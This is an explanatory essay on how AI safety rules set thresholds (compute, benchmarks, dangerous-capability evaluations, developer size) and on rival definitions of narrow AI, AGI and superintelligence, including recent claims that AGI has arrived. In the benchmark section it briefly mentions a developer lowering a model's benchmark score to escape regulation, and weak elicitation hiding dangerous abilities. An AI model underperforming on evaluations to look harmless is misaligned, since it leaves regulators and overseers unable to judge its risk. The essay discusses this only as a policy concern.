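# Capability thresholds and the categories of narrow, general and superintelligent AI in safety rules

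## What a safety threshold is and what a good one must do

A safety threshold is a stated line that triggers a duty, a restriction or a ban when an AI model or its developer crosses it. The duty may be as light as notifying a regulator or as heavy as halting development. Lawmakers and companies set thresholds because AI models differ widely in what they can do. A rule strict enough for a model that can write and run software on its own would be absurd for one that filters spam.

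Public debate often sorts AI into narrow, general and superintelligent, and safety rules could start to apply where one category gives way to the next. Other proposals set the threshold by the amount of computation that went into a model, or by testing it for particular dangerous abilities. Any of these lines will look somewhat arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, acknowledge that this is also true of speed limits, which governments set even though nothing special happens between 65 and 66 miles per hour.

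### The parts of a threshold

A threshold consists of a property, a test for that property, and a consequence when the test is positive. For the drink-driving limit, the property is the concentration of alcohol in a driver's body. The test compares the measured concentration with a legal limit, which in England, Wales and Northern Ireland is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood or 35 micrograms per 100 millilitres of breath, according to the Sentencing Council's *Drink driving*. The consequence is that anyone who drives above the limit commits an offence under section 5 of the UK's *Road Traffic Act 1988*.

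Blood alcohol limits are meant to prevent crashes. They use alcohol concentration as a proxy, a quantity that is easy to measure and stands in for one that is hard to measure. Scotland's limit is lower, which shows that choosing a limit also involves judging how much danger to accept.

People arguing about AI often name only a property, such as "smarter than humans", and leave out the other two parts of a threshold. Bello (2026) objects in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that "a threshold no one can measure is a meaningless concept."

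### The kinds of line

A category threshold is based on how broad and how advanced an AI system's abilities are overall. Roughly, narrow AI handles one kind of task, artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence far exceeds them across virtually all. Definitions differ a good deal; the literature review *Concepts in advanced AI governance* collects 101 of them for 69 terms. According to the review, the older terms are already familiar to the public and do not tie a rule to one engineering method, but they are also ambiguous and hard to test for.

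Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10²⁵, the threshold in EU law, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. Compute matters to regulators because of "scaling laws", the observed tendency of models trained with more compute to make smaller prediction errors and usually to become more capable.

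A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. A safety rule could take effect at a given score, but it would also have to specify the harness, the software around the model in a test (its tools, memory and instructions), because changing the harness can change the score. Heim and Koessler also warn that a developer might lower its model's score on a specific benchmark to escape regulation, with little loss in the model's actual capabilities.

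A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, usually one specific dangerous thing, such as helping a person build a biological weapon. Testers check for this ability with dangerous-capability evaluations. Some of these measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's best performance, and weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Crossing a threshold usually triggers a requirement for safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering misuse, and protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.

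The last kind of threshold is the developer's size, measured by revenue or headcount. Anyone with access to the accounts can check it, but it gives little information about the model. A working group convened by California's governor cautioned against developer-level thresholds because they could miss important players, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Size can still supplement other thresholds. California's law first identifies models by their compute, then uses annual revenue above $500 million to identify the well-resourced developers, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

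### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

People often use "risk threshold" and "capability threshold" interchangeably. A risk threshold is an accepted probability of a stated harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template: an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points.

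Other industries have set numerical risk limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

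A dangerous capability causes harm only if someone has the will and the means to use it and society's defences fail. The same capability can therefore carry different risks in different years. Risk thresholds account for this. They can also measure different dangers in one unit, such as expected deaths, so that a company isn't unintentionally stricter about cyberattacks than about pathogens.

The trouble is the estimate. Aviation has a long record of flights to count from, and nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. A company that must stay under a number also has a reason to produce a low one. Koessler and colleagues therefore give risk thresholds a background role:

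1. Decide what level of risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the limit, and use that as the capability threshold in daily decisions.

They want the risk figure to inform the capability threshold but not to set it mechanically. This seems right as long as the probabilities are mostly guesses, though it leaves much to the judgment of whoever draws up the risk model. In 2024 they judged that companies were mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. A threshold's label is also a poor guide to its type. They noted that OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds" although it had defined them by what models could do.

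### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish bright-line rules, which fix in advance the fact that decides a case, from standards, which state an aim and leave its application to judgment. British drink-driving law has both. Section 5, with its prescribed limit, is a rule. Section 4 is a standard. It makes it an offence to drive while "unfit to drive through drink or drugs", which means that the person's ability to drive properly is impaired, whatever their alcohol reading.

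At the roadside, an officer uses an approved device to check whether a driver is over the limit. To check for impairment, a specially approved officer watches the driver perform set tasks, following a code of practice on which tasks to set and what to infer from them. The impairment test is slower and more open to dispute, but it can catch a driver who is under the limit and still cannot drive safely.

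*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) draws the same contrast between a 70-mile-per-hour limit and an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed" (it calls standards "principles"). Rules give companies certainty and cost less to enforce. But they go out of date quickly, and they reward box-ticking or outright gaming, as in the paper's example of Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. The rule-writer must also know beforehand what good conduct looks like. Standards adapt better and let the company, which often knows more than the regulator, work out how to comply. However, they create uncertainty, are expensive to enforce and carry some risk of arbitrary treatment.

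For the most advanced AI, Schuett and colleagues would start mainly with principles under close oversight and move toward rules as knowledge grows. One assumption they state is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at specifying them in detail. Someone who doubts this should want more rules from the start.

A compute figure is clearly a rule. "Human-level across most cognitive tasks" sounds like a rule, but it works as a standard until somebody lists the tasks and the pass marks. Capability thresholds often fall between the two. Bello describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set a threshold at models that could "significantly help" certain groups to make chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model met those words on a very literal reading, but argued that it did not pose the risk they were meant to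 capture. The model had crossed the threshold if it is read as a rule, but not if it is read as a standard. Anthropic rewrote the threshold the next month.

### Five tests for a good threshold

Several authors have listed what a good threshold needs. Heim and Koessler name six useful features of training compute, Arnold and Bernardo arrive at seven considerations, and California's statute tells its technology department to weigh some of the same points when it reviews the law's definitions. The lists overlap enough to boil down to five tests:

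1. The line tracks danger.
2. Someone other than the developer can measure it.
3. A model meets it before the harm occurs.
4. It keeps its meaning as techniques change.
5. A developer can tell in advance whether it is covered.

A threshold tracks danger better when fewer uncertain steps separate the property it measures from the harm. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy" because each of these correlations is imperfect. A threshold based on measured capability relies only on the last one.

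Outside measurement matters because developers have a stake in the result. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the state's working group argues that third-party evaluators are also more numerous and more diverse in background than any internal team, but that companies' terms of service often forbid their research. Outsiders can check compute more easily, because the firm that rents out the chips can verify how much a customer used without seeing the data or the model's design.

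Candidate thresholds differ greatly in how early a developer can assess them. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, from the planned design and the amount of data. It can test capabilities only once there is a model to test, and count users only after releasing a product. Bello points out that companies use some models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, so even a test before release may come late.

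A threshold can lose its meaning in at least two ways, because technical progress can make it outdated and an adversary can design around it. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* gives an example of each. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second, but chips improved so fast that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit.

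Arnold and Bernardo expect AI thresholds to become outdated too. For compute thresholds, they cite more efficient algorithms, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one) and models that do more of their computing while answering. They propose that the law require regular updates. California's statute requires a review by January 2027 and every year after that.

Developers need advance notice partly for fairness and partly because training is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, assuming a rental price they admit is optimistic. A developer who learns only after training that the model falls under a strict rule has already spent that money. With a compute threshold, developers usually know beforehand whether the rule will apply, because models tend to differ in training compute by large multiples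 and few fall close to the threshold.

### Errors on both sides of the line

A false positive is a model that crosses the threshold but poses little danger. A false negative is a dangerous model that stays below it. Lawyers call a rule that produces many false positives overinclusive, and one that produces many false negatives underinclusive.

Suppose that developers release 200 models in a year and four of them are dangerous. A low threshold covers 20 models, including three of the dangerous ones, which gives 17 false positives and one false negative. A higher threshold covers five models, including two of the dangerous ones, which gives three false positives and two false negatives. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a regulator needs to use a property that tracks danger more closely. Arnold and Bernardo warn that both kinds of error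 can increase as a threshold ages, because it still covers large models that have proved harmless and misses small ones that have become dangerous.

Which error is worse depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If it triggers only a notice to the government, catching the third dangerous model is well worth 17 needless notices. If it triggers a ban, the same threshold keeps 17 harmless models from the public, and there will be pressure to raise it. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend attaching light, reversible duties to crude measures and saving burdensome ones for measures that track risk more closely. On their plan, compute works rather like a roadside breath test, which indicates only that a driver is likely to be over the limit. Compute picks out the models that deserve a closer look, and capability evaluations then determine which safeguards those models need.

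## Definitions of narrow, general and superintelligent AI

*Concepts in advanced AI governance* points out that if a law used the term "AGI" without defining it, courts in many countries would look for the term's ordinary meaning. AGI doesn't really have an ordinary meaning, since researchers and companies have proposed many definitions, mostly to guide research or track progress. Few of these definitions come with a test that a regulator could run.

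### Where the terms came from

In 1965, decades before anyone used the term AGI, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass even the cleverest person at intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that name. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) follow Bostrom in defining superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

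Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on military technology. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over nearly any industrial or military work that needs human intelligence. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) write that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same term in 2001. He suggested it for a book by Ben Goertzel, who made it the title.

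Legg described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is close to how many people use the term today. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) find this description ambiguous about which tasks and which people it refers to. Much of the later work on definitions tries to resolve one or both of these ambiguities.

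Narrow AI, the older and simpler idea, is AI for one task or one family of tasks, such as recognising faces or playing chess.

### Universal intelligence

Legg later looked for a definition that did not mention people. An IQ score ranks a person against other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute scale for machines because they thought ranking them this way would work badly, as machines may outperform one another by many orders of magnitude and keep improving.

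Their model has an agent that interacts with an environment. The agent takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and then acts again. A game of chess can be an environment, and so can betting on coin tosses. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum Σ runs over every environment μ in a set E. In words:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
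- E contains every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

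Suppose only three environments existed, with shortest programs of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that collected the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A generalist that collected half the reward in all three would score about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. This is why Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

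The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same first four numbers and then 58, but nobody would consider 58 the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link that Legg and Hutter draw between intelligence and good decisions, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting would also be awkward in a safety rule. A realistic simulation of a virology laboratory would need a very long program and so get little weight, which means an agent's success there would hardly change its total score.

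Nobody can compute the score. Establishing K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, requires showing that no shorter program does so. Some shorter programs run forever, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are slow. A researcher who finds a short program therefore has an upper limit for K(μ) but may never learn whether a shorter one exists. The score also sums over infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and concede that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

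*From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score as an ideal measure to explain what progress in AI means, but warns that two agents with similar scores may have very different abilities because they may specialise in different tasks. For example, one might excel at breaking into computer networks and the other at translation, and a safety regulator would care much more about that difference than about the score.

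### Skill and the ability to acquire it

An agent's universal intelligence does not depend on the source of its ability, which could be winning moves that programmers wrote in by hand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) treats the source as central. He argues that developers can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so high performance reveals little about how the system would handle something new.

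In Chollet's formal model, an intelligent system writes a "skill program" to perform a task:

1. During training, the task presents a situation, the current skill program responds, and a scoring function returns a score and some feedback.
2. The system revises itself in the light of the feedback and writes a new skill program.
3. When training ends, the last skill program faces new situations without any further help from the system.
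4. The program's average score in these new situations is its skill.

Chollet treats intelligence as a property of the system that wrote the program. He defines it as how efficiently the system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far new situations differ from those it has met before. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play an unfamiliar game equally well, but one practises for ten hours and the other for ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

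Chollet thinks people confuse skill with intelligence because the two go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, because its engineers supplied the intelligence.

François Chollet does not claim that his definition of intelligence is the only correct one, and he accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when a system only has to perform a task fixed in advance. He also proposed ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on which a system cannot get far by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure little more than aptitude for that kind of puzzle. It also warns of the opposite risk, that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems easily meet them.

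A model's skill and its learning efficiency both matter for safety rules. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen is dangerous even if it needed a great deal of training data to gain that skill. A model that learns efficiently may soon do things it could not do when it was tested, so its test results may go out of date sooner.

### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, rate systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a model's English prose only with that of people fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. Their grid of the two measures includes example systems they chose in 2023.

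| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Bard |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | "Competent AGI": none |
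| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | "Expert AGI": none |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | "Virtuoso AGI": none |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | "Artificial superintelligence": none |

A general system qualifies for a level when it reaches that standard on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays at the Competent level but did mathematics and most other tasks at the Emerging level, so they counted as Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues believe Competent AGI is closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI.

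An AI system can be superhuman at one task and still be narrow. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins better than the world's top scientists, and Stockfish plays chess better than any person. Neither can do much else, so both count as "Superhuman Narrow AI". A law that restricted any AI "more intelligent than humans", with no condition about breadth, might cover Stockfish.

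The grid is much vaguer about generality than about performance. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks, and they hesitate to fix the share that a system must pass, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%. The grid also has only two columns. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this because it makes every system either narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they instead propose five levels of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. A model that writes software and checks proofs but cannot discuss history would be easier to place on their scale.

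Performance is also harder to rate than the percentiles suggest, because it can depend on the user's skill. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But they suspected that it was only Competent in practice, since few users knew how to write good prompts for it.

### Autonomy and economic value

The best-known definition of AGI from a developer is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR). This definition at least suggests which tasks to test, because statisticians already sort paid work into occupations and tasks. Morris and colleagues like economic value as a potential yardstick, but they object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity,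 may have no clear economic value.

Morris and colleagues also see a timing problem. A system creates economic value only after someone deploys it, and legal or social obstacles may delay deployment long after the system can do the work. A safety threshold based on economic value could therefore take effect too late. They would instead judge a system by what it could do if someone deployed it.

Other definitions use only economic results. METR mentions world economic growth of 10% a year and $100 billion in profits, a figure that reportedly comes from dealings between OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. METR's own working definition is based on ability and covers AI that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months.

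The physicist Anthony Aguirre defines full AGI as a system with high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, he writes that such a system could perform roughly all human intellectual tasks autonomously, at or beyond expert level, and could learn efficiently and apply its knowledge to new fields. He acknowledges that no human meets this standard. He also defines "weak" AGI, which works at an average human level, and "partial" AGI, which works at expert level on most tasks but with limited autonomy.

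Describing a system's intelligence, generality and autonomy separately shows differences that the term AGI obscures. AlphaFold is highly intelligent, in Aguirre's sense, but neither general nor autonomous. A fully self-driving car would be autonomous and very good at one thing. *From AGI to ASI* describes "oracles", which might answer questions at a superintelligent level but pursue no goals of their own. An oracle could be placed at the top of the Morris grid but would fall outside both OpenAI's definition and Aguirre's.

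Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from "AI as a Tool" up to "AI as an Agent". People choose how much independence to give a system, so a developer may build a very capable model and let it act only under close supervision. This is a good reason to leave autonomy out of a definition of capability, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a safety rule, because a system that acts alone can do harm before anyone notices. A rule that includes autonomy also has a gap, since a user could connect an oracle to software that carries out its answers.

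### Ten domains and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues specify both the people and the tasks that Legg's description left open. They define AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. Their tasks come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of cognitive testing. They divide cognition into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

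| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
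| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58%, perhaps from a different version of the paper. The same group seems to have done no later scoring. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still takes its figures from the 2025 table, from which we can learn little about newer models.

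The framework consists of task descriptions, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two graders may arrive at different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage, because narrow automatic tests go out of date and developers sometimes train on them. It would be a drawback in a law, because a developer could dispute every point.

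Adding up the domain scores can also hide a serious weakness. A model that earns all 10 points in nine domains and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and liken the model's condition to amnesia. A model with 9 points in each of the ten domains would have no serious weakness but would also score 90%, so both would meet a 90% threshold.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would separate the two models. The second would keep its 90%, and the model with a zero for memory would drop to zero. But zero would be a strange safety rating for a model that reasons and does mathematics as well as an educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. They also define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately, and note that such systems could arrive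 before AGI.

Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose ten faculties of their own, including attention, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. For each one, testers would report the percentage of people whom the system outperforms, without combining the results into a total score. The list leaves out speed, which counts for as much as reasoning in the Hendrycks score, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. The framework is not yet ready for use because several of the faculties lack good tests.

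The two groups also disagree about tools. Developers often make up for a model's poor memory by giving it very long inputs or a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. For safety purposes, testing the whole system seems better, because someone misusing it would have the tools too.

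### How far above human is superintelligence?

Definitions of superintelligence differ on how to classify a system that is slightly better than the best living expert at every cognitive task. Morris and colleagues would call it a superintelligence, because it outperforms every human and their grid sets no minimum margin. Bostrom would not, because his definition requires a system to greatly exceed human performance. Aguirre would call it full AGI if it worked autonomously. He reserves "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass human capabilities across all domains and outperform humanity's collective expertise.

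Even the Morris standard is hard to test. Chess has ratings and championships that show who the best players are, but most cognitive tasks have nothing comparable. Burnell and colleagues caution that no practical sample of people is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and that the top score in a sample is especially uncertain. Some superhuman abilities might have no human baseline. Morris and colleagues suggest communicating with animals as an example.

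### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Breadth | Level and comparison | Autonomy | Learning | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | Absolute scale, no humans | Built into the model of an agent | Counts only through reward | None |
| Chollet | A chosen range of tasks | Efficiency compared with humans | Not required | The core of the definition | None |
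| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | Most non-physical tasks | Median skilled adult | Separate scale | Required | None |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than "humans" | Required | Not mentioned | Determines which tasks count |
| Aguirre, full AGI | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Expert or better | Required | Required | None |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive domains | Well-educated adult | Not required | Part of the score | None |

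Part of the disagreement about breadth is over whether a general system must be able to do physical tasks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks for judging AGI, and one of them, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, requires a robot. Most of the other definitions leave physical tasks out. Definitions also differ on how many gaps a general system may have. Hendrycks and colleagues award one point for keeping a musical beat, so a model that could do everything else would score 99% and, on a strict reading, would not be AGI. Morris and colleagues would probably ignore such a specialised failure.

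The choice of comparison group can also change how a system is classified. Burnell and colleagues would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Suppose that a model drafts contracts better than 80% of those adults but worse than 70% of lawyers. It is well above the median for those adults but misses the Competent level on the Morris grid, where the comparison is only with people who have the skill. At the other extreme, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition of AGI as AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans, which other writers would call superintelligence.

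The definitions differ most on learning when a model earns full marks in nine domains but forgets what it learns. It is 90% of the way to AGI by the Hendrycks score. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as a prerequisite for generality, so they might not count it as general. Chollet would ask how quickly it could pick up a new skill before forgetting it.

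## Where general intelligence begins, and whether it has been reached

General intelligence has no clear boundary, partly because the term is vague, people use it to mean different things, and a model's abilities can be uneven. Better testing can greatly reduce the difficulty caused by uneven abilities, but it can do almost nothing to resolve disagreement over what the term means.

### Vagueness, uneven abilities and rival concepts

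A word is vague when it has borderline cases, as "bald" does. If general intelligence meant matching the median adult on enough cognitive tasks, a system that managed 2% of the tasks would clearly lack it and one that managed 99% would clearly have it, but no experiment could show whether it begins at 80% or 81%. Lawmakers can still pick a number, as they do with speed limits.

Uneven abilities are a different problem because there is no single scale on which to set a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally, but someone who considers memory indispensable would not accept that GPT-5's high scores elsewhere make up for its zero in memory storage. Further testing helps by revealing weaknesses that developers can then work on. If a later model matches people in all ten domains, people will no longer need to agree on the weights, because the result will be the same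 under any weighting.

Testing helps much less when people disagree about the concept itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares the Morris grid, the Hendrycks score and Chollet's learning efficiency, and concludes that they measure three different quantities. It cites the 2023 dispute over a paper that claimed to find "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics largely accepted the paper's account of what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

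The preprint borrows an explanation from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who wrote about "essentially contested concepts" in politics, art and morality. People use these terms both to describe a thing and to judge it, so competent speakers go on disagreeing about them however much evidence they share. "Intelligence" is at least partly such a concept. A vote can still settle a definition for practical purposes when more observations would not, as when astronomers voted in 2006 for a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto.

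The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, imagines an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible typed input. It could answer as well as a person, but Maudlin thinks nobody would call it intelligent. Anyone who defines intelligence purely by what a system does has to call the table intelligent. Maudlin also considers how a system produces its answers, so he could deny that the table is intelligent even if its test results were perfect.

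### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google Research and Peter Norvig, Google's former director of research, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that chatbots had achieved the most important part of AGI. They based this on the ability of one model to handle a huge range of topics, languages and tasks, including tasks its developers had not planned for. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer. ENIAC was slow and limited by later standards, but it was general-purpose, and engineers improved on it for decades.

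On this view, a system becomes general first and competent later. In the Morris grid, the same chatbots count as "Emerging AGI", and much of the disagreement is therefore only about how good a general system must be to be called AGI. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, treated the claim as another breathless announcement in a field with a long record of them. He recalled that Marvin Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. That record is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't show that any particular claim is false.

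Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then remove requirements that no individual person meets, such as perfect accuracy or mastery of every field. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the three tiers of evidence they use:

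- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They argue that leading models have reached the first two, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans.

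Chen and colleagues accept that the concept of general intelligence is vague and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but they think clear cases are enough. For example, a person has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, however well it calculates.

They also answer several objections. They write that a model that never acts unprompted can still be intelligent, like the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Some critics complain that models need far more examples than children do, and they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. Chollet would reject this reply because he defines intelligence by how fast a system learns.

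Their answer about bodies is weaker. They point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence, and they regard the demand for a body as bias toward humans. But Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, noted that their own definition is based on what humans can do, which includes controlling a body. They could limit the definition to non-physical tasks, but they would then be choosing which human abilities count. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the comment's slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

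### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He told reporters that AGI had arrived in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). He particularly emphasized Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does.

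When asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract (he meant OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this as an admission that AGI has become a marketing term. Information Age reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

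A few days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Both also have money at stake. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the term still matters to OpenAI, which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. Brockman may still be right, but his claim can't be checked without a definition.

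### The denials

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the most detailed reply to Chen and colleagues in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable ability in new situations, and that people now claim it has been reached based on benchmark scores. Developers increasingly train models on the benchmarks themselves or on very similar data, so a high score may not carry over to real work.

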